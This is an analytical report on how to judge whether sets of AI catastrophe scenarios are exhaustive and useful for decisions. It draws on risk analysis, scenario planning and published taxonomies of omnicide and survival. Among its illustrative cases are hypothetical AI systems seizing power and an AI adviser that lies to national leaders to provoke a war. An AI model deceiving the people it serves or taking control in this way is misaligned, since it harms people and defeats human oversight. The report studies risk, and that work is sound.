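# Judging whether sets of AI catastrophe scenarios are exhaustive and useful for decisions

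## Scenarios, scenario sets and the tests they can be put to

A scenario is a description of one way the future could unfold. Planners may present it as a combination of values for a few uncertain features of the world, as a causal chain, or as a story. This report calls those uncertain features "factors" (other names in the literature include drivers, parameters, axes and critical uncertainties). A scenario set is the group of scenarios that one analysis uses together. Governments, AI laboratories and researchers use such sets to think about how AI could go badly wrong and to plan against it. A set usually contains only four or five scenarios, while the future could take a very large number of forms, so people who rely on a set need a way to tell whether it is a good one.

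A set of AI catastrophe scenarios can fail in the same ways as a household's list of reasons its old car might not start (flat battery, empty tank, broken starter motor). The list is enough most mornings, but it can miss the cause that matters, count one cause twice, or lead the household to buy the wrong equipment.

### Scenarios and their neighbours

Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, collected 405 published statements about what a scenario is, kept the 77 that define the term, and counted the words in them. About 45 per cent of the frequent words concern the future and the outside world, over which the planner has little control. Another 34 per cent describe a good scenario, which is possible, plausible, internally consistent and told as a narrative. The remaining 21 per cent concern how scenarios relate to each other. By these definitions, scenarios come in sets, and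 those in a set should differ in some way that matters and overlap little. The sample draws heavily on one school of planning, which may partly explain the emphasis on narrative. None of the 26 most common words means "complete"; the closest is "range", which is used five times.

People often use "scenario" to mean a forecast, a risk taxonomy or a threat model, but these are better kept apart. A forecast gives a probability, such as a 1.3 per cent chance that the car will not start tomorrow. A risk taxonomy sorts risks into kinds, such as electrical, fuel and mechanical. A threat model traces a causal path to a harm: someone leaves the boot light on, the battery drains overnight, and the starter motor has no current. A scenario may contain a threat model, but it usually describes more of the surrounding world. An example is a week of hard frost with a weak battery, a bus strike and a hospital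 appointment on Thursday. The household can test a plan against it.

A scenario need not describe any harm. The research organisation Convergence Analysis cites a set by the economist Anton Korinek that varies only the arrival date of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across the full range of mental work): business as usual, about twenty years, or about five. A single story, however detailed, is not a set. The think tank CFG contrasts multi-branch sets, such as Shell's energy scenarios, with Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like*, a single narrative about advanced AI from 2021. A single narrative has no other scenario to overlap with, but it omits nearly all other possibilities.

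### What counts as an AI catastrophe

An AI catastrophe is very large-scale harm for which an AI system, or someone's use of one, is an essential cause. Writers disagree about how large the harm must be. The most severe cases are existential catastrophes, which Convergence Analysis says include human extinction, permanent human disempowerment and dystopia. A massive cyberattack or an accidental market crash would not be existential, since neither directly threatens humanity's future. Convergence Analysis argues that planning should still include such events, because AI-made misinformation could weaken a society's response to a later and worse threat, while a limited accident could serve as a warning and improve that response.

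Most published AI catastrophe scenarios belong to one or more of six families:

- Misuse: people deliberately use AI to do harm, for instance to attack computer networks or develop weapons.
- Accident: an AI system fails, or an organisation handles it carelessly, and nobody intended the result.
- Misalignment: an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend.
- Competitive or structural pressure: rivalry between companies or states pushes each of them into risks that none would choose alone.
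- Concentration of power: a small group uses its control of AI to escape the checks that others have on it.
- Gradual loss of human influence: people hand over work and decisions until they can no longer steer the outcome, without any single moment of failure.

Four of the six families (misuse, accident, misalignment and structural pressure) correspond, under slightly different names, to the taxonomies of Dan Hendrycks and colleagues and of Kyle Kilian and colleagues. Convergence Analysis judges that these four classes likely include every plausible threat model for an existential catastrophe. If so, they already cover the other two families. A power grab would count as misuse or as a product of rivalry, and a slow loss of influence as structural pressure. Many people still find it natural to list these two separately. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of five scenarios for policymakers from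 the UK Government Office for Science, presents AI systems outside human control and human dependence on AI as distinct sources of serious harm. The six families are therefore useful as a vocabulary, but adding up their probabilities could count the same scenario twice.

### Two traditions

In the 1950s, the strategist Herman Kahn began writing hypothetical stories about nuclear war at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that then worked mainly for the US military. Spaniol and Rowland repeat an account in which the humorist Leo Rosten suggested calling them "scenarios", Hollywood's old word for screenplays, and Kahn liked the word because it emphasised storytelling more than forecasting. The French government took up similar methods in the same decade. Pierre Wack started scenario work at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in 1971, two years before the oil shock, and other firms followed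 Shell's example. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual product as a small set of contrasting, plausible futures, which planners use without trying to make predictions.

Whether a scenario seems plausible depends on who is judging it. Chermack and colleagues describe a case at NASA's Johnson Space Center, whose director asked in 2005 for a twenty-year strategy. A team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios, including one in which the centre linked NASA with commercial and international partners. Many of the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006, they rejected the team's scenarios and wrote their own, which kept to the familiar question of where astronauts should go next. The discussion later shifted the centre's strategy,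 and SpaceX began flying NASA's astronauts in 2020. The episode is awkward for a tradition that measures rigour by plausibility, and Chermack and colleagues concede that the field has no standard objective criteria for judging a scenario's quality.

Engineers came to scenarios from the other end, by way of machines that fail. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet of scenario, probability and damage, and the risk is the whole set of triplets. With invented figures, the household's list would look like this:

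| What can happen | Failures per 1,000 mornings | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Flat battery | 10 | 30 minutes |
| Empty tank | 2 | 45 minutes |
| Broken starter motor | 1 | 300 minutes |
| Anything else | ? | ? |

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula that risk is probability times consequence. In the table, the formula rates flat batteries and broken starters equally, because the household loses 300 minutes per thousand mornings to each, but only the broken starter makes someone miss a flight. They also pointed out that each row is really a category, as "pipe break" in a nuclear plant covers breaks of many kinds and sizes. The categories should therefore be mutually exclusive, so that no case falls into more than one. If someone adds "hard frost" to the household's list with 6 failures per thousand, because frost caused six of the ten flat batteries, the listed causes add up to 19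 failures instead of 13, although the car is as reliable as before.

The bottom row is a residual class, which holds every case that the named scenarios do not. Kaplan and Garrick added it in reply to critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US analysis of nuclear accidents. The critics said that any list of scenarios is finite while the possibilities are infinite, so they could never trust the result. An "other" row makes the list exhaustive, meaning that every possible case within its scope falls into at least one class, but the question mark remains. Kaplan and Garrick also made an argument that applies to AI policy. The alternatives to building reactors have unlisted consequences too, so incompleteness alone is no reason to favour one option over another.

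This tradition relies largely on two diagrams. A fault tree starts from an undesired event, such as "the car does not start", and works backwards to the combinations of faults that would produce it. Logic gates join the faults, with an OR gate where any one of them is enough (flat battery or empty tank) and an AND gate where all must occur together (main fuel pump fails and backup pump fails).

An event tree works forwards from an initiating event to the sequences of events that could follow it, and gives each branch a conditional probability. If leaving a car's light on overnight drains the battery half the time, and the neighbour with the jump leads is away one day in five, leaving it on strands the household one time in ten.

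Either diagram can look more complete than it is. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, warn that the faults in a tree "are not exhaustive", because analysts include only those they consider realistic. The handbook, written for NASA, also reports that a calculation early in the Apollo programme gave an unacceptably low probability of getting astronauts to the moon and back. NASA responded by largely abandoning quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

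Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001) observed that different methods of identifying scenarios can yield different sets for the same problem. They found this conceptually awkward, since the set is part of their definition of risk, but no trouble in practice. That practical conclusion is harder to accept for AI. Engineers can usually spot a bad list of car faults by comparing it with a long record of breakdowns, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to compare a set of scenarios with.

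### Deep uncertainty

Given enough time, the household could fill in its table by counting. Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019), in *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems*, distinguish this kind of uncertainty, where probabilities come from past frequencies or prior reasoning, from "unknown unknowns", events that nobody had thought to list. Planners use a broader term, deep uncertainty, for situations where counting fails. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as a situation where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of the following: how the main forces in a system relate to each other, what probabilities to give the key variables, and how to value the possible outcomes. The Government Office for Science applies the term where even the range of possibilities is unknown.

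AI seems to meet most of these criteria. Convergence Analysis reviews a large survey of AI experts by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which answers varied widely and depended on how the questions were phrased. Grace and colleagues cautioned against treating the answers as a reliable guide. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress run by the prediction platform Metaculus, practised forecasters only narrowly beat chance. A separate analysis of other AI questions on the platform reached a more favourable conclusion, though it also found them harder than most. The most striking evidence comes from a Forecasting Research Institute tournament in which domain experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of prediction, debated existential risks for months and had incentives to persuade each other. The two groups' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI did not converge.

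When forecasts disagree this much, planners can ask how a plan would fare in several futures instead of asking which future is most likely. RAND contrasts this approach with "predict-then-act" planning and recommends looking for robust options, which perform acceptably across many scenarios even if they are best in none. Breakdown cover is robust in this sense. A mechanic on call is slower than jump leads for a flat battery or a can of petrol for an empty tank, but can handle both problems and most of those the list omits.

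The poor record of forecasts weakens the case for forecasting, but it does not show that scenarios lead to better decisions. Convergence Analysis, which advocates scenario planning as a complement to forecasting, acknowledges that most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, so the planner must judge which group is more likely. The Government Office for Science does not assess the likelihood of its five scenarios, so a department whose policy works in three of them has to make that judgement itself.

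### Five questions to ask of a set

The two traditions use scenario sets for different purposes. Kaplan and Garrick need classes that are exhaustive and mutually exclusive because they assign probabilities to them and add them up. The Government Office for Science states that its scenarios are neither, and that the real future will contain elements of each. This is reasonable for stress-testing a policy, since the household can check how it would manage in a frost without first listing every other cause of trouble. The danger is in using a set made for one purpose for the other, such as by giving five overlapping stories percentages that sum to a hundred. Five questions can be asked of any set, with its intended purpose in mind.

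1. Does it leave cases out? The household's list omits a dead key fob, and nobody may notice until the morning it happens; psychologists have run experiments on this very blindness with a list of car faults. Coverage is the share of the possible cases that a set represents, and it means little until someone says how they measured it.

2. Does it count cases twice? Overlap is the degree to which two scenarios describe the same cases or test the same thing. "Hard frost" and "flat battery" inflate a total when someone adds them up. In a stress test the cost is different: two of the household's few rehearsals go on the same weakness.

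3. Does it distort probability judgements? If the list replaces "flat battery" with "old battery", "light left on" and "loose terminal", people may judge battery trouble more likely than they did before, although nothing about the car has changed.

4. Does it change a choice? A household that would buy breakdown cover whatever the list contained has gained nothing from the list, at least for that purchase. Chermack and colleagues report a study of climate scenarios at 24 large Australian companies, most of which gave little detail on how the scenarios had informed their strategy.

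5. Can anyone observe which scenario is under way? An indicator is an observation, specified in advance, that should change belief about this. An engine that turns over without firing points towards the fuel and away from the battery. Indicators for AI scenarios can be harder to find. Two of the Government Office for Science's five, one with an economic boom and many new jobs and the other with widespread labour displacement, assume the same level of AI capability, so even a perfect measure of what AI can do would not tell them apart.

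## Lists that are exhaustive by definition

An analyst can make a list exhaustive without knowing much about the world, by asking yes-or-no questions. Suppose the household asks of its dead car, "Does the starter motor turn the engine?" Every possible breakdown falls under either yes or no. The household can then put another question to the yes cases ("Is fuel reaching the engine?") and so on. Each question divides a class into the cases that have some property and the cases that lack it, so nothing can escape, including breakdowns that nobody has thought of. A chain of *n* such questions gives *n* + 1 classes. (Asking every question of every case would give a grid of combinations instead.)

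The list still has a residual class, but its name makes that less obvious. "The starter motor does not turn the engine" covers flat batteries, dead key fobs and wiring damaged by mice. The household can be certain that this class includes every such cause and still have little idea what the causes are.

### Five classes of omnicide

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, apply this method to events in which AI leads to the killing of all or almost all humans. They begin by asking whether an intent to kill lay behind the event. If so, they ask who held it: a state, another human institution, individuals or an AI system. This gives five classes, each with a story to illustrate it:

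1. Unintentional: robots take over the economy and cover farmland with solar panels, and most people starve.
2. States: governments program drone fleets to retaliate when anyone crosses a "red line", and one violation leads to another until the war is global.
3. Institutions: a robotics company in conflict with governments releases a lethal pathogen and keeps the vaccine for its staff.
4. Individuals: small groups rehearse the destruction of humanity in simulated worlds until they have a plan that works.
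5. AI: AI systems seize power, build an economy that does not need people, and harvest the biosphere for materials, humans included.

Critch and Tsimerman state that the five classes are exhaustive, since any omnicidal event falls into at least one. This is almost true by definition. An event is either intended or not, but classifying intended events by who intended them relies on a list of things that can have intentions. Strictly, the last class should be "AI or anything else", but this hardly matters because the current list leaves out only something like hostile aliens.

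"At least one" allows for more than one, so the classes can overlap. Critch and Tsimerman remove the overlap with a first-match rule, which puts each event in the earliest class that fits. If the classes in order are *A*₁ to *A*₅, the rule replaces each *A*ₖ with the part of it outside *A*₁, …, *A*ₖ₋₁. The new classes don't overlap, and together they cover exactly what the old ones did. The rule works on any list in any order, but the order affects which label an event gets.

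Suppose an AI adviser that wants humanity dead falsely tells a country's leaders that a neighbour is about to attack. The leaders order a strike on the neighbour's troops, and automated weapons on both sides escalate until almost everyone is dead. Critch and Tsimerman borrow the doctrine of transferred intent from homicide law, so an omnicide counts as intentional if someone meant to kill only some people and almost everyone died as a result. The leaders meant to kill soldiers, so the omnicide counts as intentional on their part. Because states come before AI in the list, it is classed as an omnicide by a state, but it would be classed as an omnicide by AI if AI came first.

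The effect on a count can be large. Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst imagines 600 omnicides. In 300 only a state intends to kill, in 200 only an AI system does, and in 100 both do, as in the example.

| Order of the questions | Labelled "states" | Labelled "AI" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| States before AI | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| AI before states | 300 | 300 | 600 |

The order of the categories changes their shares but not the total. States look twice as dangerous as AI systems when states come first, and equally dangerous when AI comes first. If the mixed cases all depend on a lying adviser, a measure that kept AI systems from ever forming an intent to kill would prevent 300 of these omnicides under either order, but a reader of the top row would expect it to prevent 200.

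One of Critch and Tsimerman's stories may have this problem. In their example for "institutions", a government attacks a robotics company with military force before any company releases the pathogen. Under the first-match rule, the story belongs in "states" instead if the government's intent to kill helped cause the final disaster.

### Deriving the ways to survive

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, list ways for humanity to survive instead of ways for it to die. They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If both premises are true, humanity is doomed, so any future in which it survives must make at least one of them false. Each premise can fail in two ways, which gives four "survival stories":

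- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: some of these systems do have destructive goals, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

Cappelen and colleagues use "doom" to mean that, within a few thousand years, humanity goes extinct, nearly goes extinct or loses so much autonomy that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They do not count a future in which AI systems hold political power but leave people largely free in their personal lives.

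They then treat the four stories as layers of protection, all of which must fail for doom to occur. If *s*₁ is the chance of a technical plateau, *s*₂ the chance of a cultural plateau given that there is no technical one, and so on, then

P(doom) = (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)(1 − *s*₃)(1 − *s*₄).

Cappelen and colleagues work this out for several imaginary people:

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Doom |
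|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

They argue that each story faces serious obstacles, so the strong optimist's figures are unreasonable and it is hard to put the chance of doom below 5 per cent. Even someone who thinks a plateau 80 per cent likely must give alignment and oversight a combined chance of at least 75 per cent to get below that. If every story has a chance of between 5 and 25 per cent, the chance of doom is between 32 and 81 per cent, but they mistakenly give the lower figure as 24.

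The words "given that" matter because someone might think alignment has an even chance overall, but only a 20 per cent chance in a world where no scientific barrier or ban has slowed anyone down. Using the 20 per cent figure raises the moderate optimist's probability of doom from 6.25 to 10 per cent. The conditional chances also work like the first-match rule, since each story counts only where the earlier ones have failed. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to a castaway whom two companies might rescue. If both send a boat and the castaway boards the first, the chance of survival is the same whichever company gets the credit.

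### Whether the survival stories are complete

The two premises cover every possible future by logic, because AI either becomes extremely powerful or does not, and if it does, it either destroys humanity or does not. The four stories are narrower because each also names a cause. For example, a war that wrecked the world's chip factories could halt AI without any scientific barrier or ban. Cappelen and colleagues discuss other awkward cases, including a shortage of research funding, a merger of humans with AI, and rescue by God or aliens. They fit most of these into the four stories by reading the definitions generously, and they acknowledge that the calculation assumes the list is exhaustive.

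In a published reply, the philosopher Leonard Dung raises one such case, in which many AI systems of similar power, all indifferent or hostile to people, might hold each other in check. Cappelen and colleagues had classed this stand-off as a limiting case of oversight, but nobody in it is overseeing anything. Dung accepts that anyone can make the list exhaustive by stretching a definition or adding a fifth story called "all other ways to survive", but he argues that this would not fix the estimate. People who have never thought of the stand-off will not have allowed for it when they estimate the probability of survival through oversight, even if the definition includes it, and they have no basis for estimating the probability of "all other ways". The method therefore tends to overstate the risk, and its result is an upper bound. Dung suggests pairing it with the usual method of adding up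 the probabilities of different stories of destruction, which gives a lower bound because it misses some of those stories.

Cappelen and colleagues agree that their figure is in principle an upper bound, and are willing to add the stand-off as a fifth story. If it had a 20 per cent chance of saving humanity after the other four had failed, the moderate optimist's estimate would fall from 6.25 to 5 per cent. They doubt that the overestimate is large. They say that when someone lists the obvious reasons why a friend might miss a party, the actual reason will seldom be missing from the list. But people have been to many parties, and nobody has any experience of surviving extremely powerful AI, so their confidence in the list has to rest on the arguments for each story.

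The formula may not even give an upper bound, because it assumes that humanity is safe from AI once a plateau has arrived. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh questions this assumption. Some risks build up as many modest AI systems spread through connected institutions, much as banks became fragile before the 2008 financial crisis without any single bank being able to wreck the economy. Cappelen and colleagues answer that AI able to cause extinction slowly is "extremely powerful" by their definition, so such a world has not reached a plateau. This keeps the argument consistent, but anyone who judged a plateau likely while thinking only of superintelligence would have to lower that estimate. They also concede that the United States and China could go to nuclear war over an AI race without either ever building powerful AI. The moderate optimist gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 75 per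 cent. If 4 per cent of those worlds ended in doom by such a route, the true figure would be 3 points higher than the formula gives, so the formula can underestimate the risk as well as overestimate it.

### From exhaustive to adequate

Critch had already given a warning about exhaustive lists two years before the omnicide paper. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sorted AI harms to whole societies with a chain of five questions about the creators of the technology. The resulting six types were:

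1. no unified group created it;
2. the creators expected no major impact;
3. they expected an impact but no substantial risk;
4. they foresaw the risk and went ahead without meaning harm;
5. criminals meant harm;
6. a state meant harm.

The first of these questions covers cases that an earlier taxonomy missed. In that taxonomy, published in 2015, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy assumed that each AI system's creators shared an intention. It therefore didn't cover events like the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off US shares within minutes.

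Critch and Russell nevertheless caution that exhaustiveness "is of course no guarantee of usefulness". Their example is a taxonomy that sorts disasters by whether the day of the month is a prime number. Nobody would act differently after reading it, even though its two classes are exhaustive, mutually exclusive and easy to assign probabilities to, since about 35 per cent of the days in a year have prime dates.

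An exhaustive list is adequate for planning only if its scope includes the outcomes that matter, someone can assess each class, and each class points to its own remedy.

The omnicide tree is most open to criticism for its scope. Critch and Tsimerman set aside extinction through infertility or falling birth rates. They argue that killings are more abrupt and so more urgent to prevent, and apologise if the omission is a mistake. The separation has some merit. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that a population that can no longer reproduce is not yet extinct, and that whether it becomes extinct depends on biology and on the technology it still has. But if nobody intervenes successfully, humanity still dies out, and the tree has no class for that outcome because nobody was killed.

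Permanent disempowerment without deaths is harder still, because writers disagree about whether it belongs in the scope at all. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) proposes that "existential risk" should primarily mean extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki also include permanent loss of human influence over civilisation's direction, even if people remain numerous and prosperous. Vredenburgh would add a world in which people's lives are permanently and unacceptably bad. The same future can be a catastrophe under one definition, survival under another and out of scope under a third:

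| Permanent outcome | Critch and Tsimerman | Cappelen and colleagues | Sienicki and Sienicki |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | Omnicide | Doom | Existential |
| AI causes births to fall until nobody is left | Out of scope | Doom | Existential |
| AI governs, and people are free only in private life | Out of scope | Survival | Existential |

Sienicki and Sienicki split the probability of an existential outcome, *E*, according to whether a civilisation-scale catastrophe, *C*, also occurs: P(*E*) = P(*E* and *C*) + P(*E* without *C*). Anyone who lists only catastrophes sets the last term to zero, intentionally or not. If sudden disasters carried a 4 per cent risk of an existential outcome and gradual disempowerment added another 3 per cent, an exhaustive list of disasters would miss three-sevenths of the total risk.

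The premise that someone can assess each class fails for the broadest classes. "Unintentional omnicide", for example, includes the robot economy, a laboratory accident and every other fatal process that nobody intended. Dung's objection applies here too, because an estimate for the class reflects only the scenarios that the estimator has thought of. Finding the missing scenarios takes other methods, and later researchers have added types that earlier lists lacked.

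Critch and Tsimerman write that each of their classes calls for different preventive measures, but some measures apply to several classes. Early detection of a new pathogen would help whether a state, a company or a terrorist group had released it. Cappelen and colleagues do better because they derive a distinct strategy from each of their four survival stories, although two of the strategies conflict. If oversight is humanity's best hope, people should prevent AI accidents. If a ban is, a serious accident might persuade governments to act. In their example, a safety technology saves a city in 2030, nobody sees a reason to stop, and a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040. They recommend making political use of accidents that happen, but do not advocate causing any. Vredenburgh adds that slowly accumulating risks may produce no useful accident before it is too late, so governments would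 need something like the stress tests that regulators run on banks. A government that knew the four stories were exhaustive would still not know which of these policies to fund.

Not all of this counts against the omnicide tree, because it has a more modest purpose. Critch and Tsimerman wrote it for people who hear that AI could cause human extinction and ask, "But how?" A sceptic who doubts that an AI system would ever want to kill anyone must still respond to four other classes, each with a concrete story. They deliberately left out policy because someone would have to hold any power to prevent omnicide, and who should hold it is a political question. An answer to "But how?" needs plausible examples more than comparable probabilities or separate remedies. This defence only partly applies to Cappelen and colleagues. They describe their four stories as one useful way of dividing up the future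 and don't claim it is the only correct one, but they also use the stories to estimate the probability of doom and recommend safety strategies.

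## Building scenarios from a grid of factors

A chain of yes-or-no questions covers every case, but its classes are often too broad to plan with. Planners who want more detail can ask every question of every case and work through the resulting grid of combinations. The standard way to do this is morphological analysis. The Swiss astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed it in the 1940s and used it to list possible designs for jet engines. Tom Ritchey, a researcher at Sweden's defence research agency, later adapted it to policy problems, where many of the factors are hard to put numbers on. It has five steps:

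1. Choose the factors.
2. List the possible values of each factor.
3. Form every combination that takes one value from each factor.
4. Judge whether each pair of values from different factors could hold together. This is the consistency assessment.
5. Discard every combination that contains a forbidden pair.

### A small example

Suppose planners choose three factors with two values each. AI either matches human researchers or stalls. Either a few companies control the strongest models or anyone can download them. Governments either enforce a treaty that bans such downloads or have no treaty. This gives eight combinations and twelve pairs of values from different factors.

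The planners rule out two of the pairs. Models can't be available for anyone to download while a ban on downloads is enforced, and the planners think governments would never bother with a treaty on a technology that had stalled.

| AI | Strongest models | Treaty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches researchers | A few companies | Yes | Keep |
| Matches researchers | A few companies | No | Keep |
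| Matches researchers | Anyone | Yes | Discard |
| Matches researchers | Anyone | No | Keep |
| Stalls | A few companies | Yes | Discard |
| Stalls | A few companies | No | Keep |
| Stalls | Anyone | Yes | Discard |
| Stalls | Anyone | No | Keep |

Five combinations remain, and the planners can write a story for each. One of the two forbidden pairs is a contradiction in terms, but the case for forbidding the other is less certain because it rests on a guess about politics. Governments might sign a treaty while AI was advancing quickly, and the treaty might then cause AI progress to stall.

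Some analysts grade the pairs to show such differences. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), which builds scenarios for the long-term future of technology on Earth, uses a scale from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency). The researchers used a language model to generate arguments about each pair, then set the score.

### Why planners judge pairs

Pairs of values are easier to think about than whole combinations, and a large grid has far fewer of them. If the factors have *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ values, the number of combinations is the product *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₙ. The number of pairs is the sum of *s*ᵢ × *s*ⱼ over every two factors, which grows much more slowly as factors are added.

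| Factors | Combinations | Pairs to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Three with two values | 8 | 12 |
| Five with two values | 32 | 40 |
| Nine with two values | 512 | 144 |
| Four with three values, one with six | 486 | 126 |
| Ten with three values, four with four | 15,116,544 | 981 |

With five two-valued factors, there are more pairs of values than full combinations, so the only gain from checking pairs is that each judgement is simpler. With six or more such factors, there are fewer pairs than combinations. A group of experts could judge 981 pairs in a few days, but could never read 15 million scenarios.

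Checking values in pairs can miss contradictions that involve three or more values. An AI project might be able to be fast and safe, fast and cheap, or safe and cheap, but not all three. Every pair would pass the check, so the impossible combination would stay in the grid. Analysts therefore still have to read the remaining combinations.

### Scoring how factors influence each other

*Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) sets out a method that considers whether one value makes another more likely, not only whether the two can coexist. Experts score how strongly each value promotes or hinders each value of the other factors, usually from −3 to +3. The scores can differ by direction, because a treaty may affect AI progress more than AI progress affects the chance of a treaty.

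Here is an invented matrix for the three factors above. Each cell scores the influence of the row's value on the column's value. The opposite of the column's value gets the same score with the sign reversed.

| Influence of | AI matches researchers | A few companies control models | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches researchers | – | +2 | +1 |
| AI stalls | – | −1 | −2 |
| A few companies control models | +2 | – | +1 |
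| Anyone can download models | −2 | – | −1 |
| Treaty | −1 | +3 | – |
| No treaty | +1 | 0 | – |

To test a combination, the analyst adds up the scores that each of its values receives from the others. In one combination, AI matches researchers, a few companies control the models and there is no treaty. "AI matches researchers" receives +2 from company control and +1 from the absence of a treaty, so it is supported with a total of +3. Company control is also supported, with a total of +2. But "treaty" receives +1 from each of the other two values, for a total of +2, while "no treaty" receives −2. The combination is inconsistent because its other two values push governments towards a treaty.

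If the analyst switches "no treaty" to "treaty", the totals become +1 for AI progress, +5 for company control and +2 for the treaty. Every value now has support, so the combination is self-consistent. In the only other self-consistent combination, AI stalls, anyone can download the models and there is no treaty.

In general, let *z*ᵢ be the value that factor *i* takes in the combination, and let *C*ᵢⱼ(*k*, *l*) be the influence of value *k* of factor *i* on value *l* of factor *j*. The combination is self-consistent if, for every factor *j* and every value *l* that it could take instead,

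Σᵢ *C*ᵢⱼ(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ *C*ᵢⱼ(*z*ᵢ, *l*).

This filter is much stricter than the pairwise one. In Weimer-Jehle's example, five acquaintances influence each other's opinions on a public question, and each can agree, disagree or be indifferent. Only 2 of the 243 combinations are self-consistent. The method also picks up indirect effects. Two of the five, Tom and Ray, share an opinion in both of these combinations, although neither influences the other directly.

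The matrix's strictness is a drawback when the scenarios are catastrophes. The pairwise check kept the combination in which AI matches researchers, anyone can download the models and there is no treaty. The matrix rules it out as unstable, because powerful models tend to end up under company control. But an unstable situation can last long enough for someone to build a weapon. A planner who kept only the two self-consistent combinations would prepare only for the world after things had settled down.

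The results can also depend heavily on a single judgement. If the experts thought a treaty would slow AI progress more and scored its influence at −3 instead of −1, the combination with the treaty would no longer be self-consistent, and only the one where AI stalls would remain.

*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) addresses this by adding random variation and sudden shocks to the scores to see which scenarios hold up. It uses 15 factors with three values each. A full matrix of that size has 1,890 scores, which may be part of why simulated experts are appealing.

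### From fifteen million combinations to four scenarios

*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) has the largest grid in the AI scenario literature that Convergence Analysis reviews. Its 14 factors include how fast AI advances, who develops it, how widely it spreads and how strong international governance is. Four factors have four possible values each and ten have three, so the paper calculates 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations. The paper reports 47 values in total, but both its factor definitions and this calculation give 46.

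To reduce this to a few scenarios, they surveyed AI researchers, risk analysts and people from AI safety forums. They received 79 sets of ratings for how likely each value was and 42 for how much it would affect society and security. They then averaged the ratings of the two values in each pair, and used an algorithm called k-means to sort the pairs into groups with similar scores. The user decides how many groups k-means should find, and they settled on four:

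- Balancing Act: countries turn inward, AI advances slowly, and cyberattacks are the main danger.
- Accelerating Change: a few technology giants gain power as AI changes society faster than institutions can adapt.
- Shadow Intelligent Networks: advanced capabilities arise from many AI systems interacting across networks.
- Emergence: during an arms race, an AI system outside the West makes a sudden leap to superintelligence.

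Kilian and colleagues write that these four "span the universe of plausible futures", but their procedure cannot support this. The algorithm grouped pairs of values, so nobody examined the 15 million full combinations. The consistency assessment may also have removed very few pairs. They clustered 1,120 pairs, but 14 factors with these values give only 981. Their appendix defines three more values, for kinds of superintelligence, and treating these as a fifteenth factor would give 1,119. If they did this, almost every pair passed the assessment.

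The averages do not make up for this, because they don't reflect whether two values are compatible. Respondents gave a likelihood rating of 27 out of 100 to AI staying roughly as capable as it was in 2022. They gave 33 to a slow transition and 45 to a fast one, in which AI goes from human level to superintelligence within days. Averaging therefore gives stagnant AI with a fast transition, which is a contradiction, a higher rating (36) than stagnant AI with a slow transition (30).

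Convergence Analysis credits the method with recognising that some combinations of values are plausible and others are not. Kilian and colleagues calculated correlations between the ratings, and these separated a family of slower, more distributed futures from one of fast, centralised ones. But they clustered average ratings for single values, and they had told respondents to judge each value independently. The four stories are therefore best read as four contrasting ideas about AI that a large survey helped to select.

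### Smaller grids

The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) started with a much smaller grid for *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), the predecessor of its 2026 set. After workshops and desk research, it grouped 27 uncertainties into five factors: AI capability, access to the technology, safety, level of use and global cooperation. It gave each factor two extreme values, which it called "unrealistically binary" but necessary to keep the number of scenarios manageable.

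The team checked every value against every other and cut the 32 combinations to 13. Experts then voted for the five they found diverse and interesting enough. These became "Unpredictable Advanced AI", "AI Disrupts the Workforce", "AI 'Wild West'", "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" and "AI Disappoints". The team waited until this stage to restore the detail it had removed. Capability in the "Wild West" scenario, for example, ended up halfway between the extremes.

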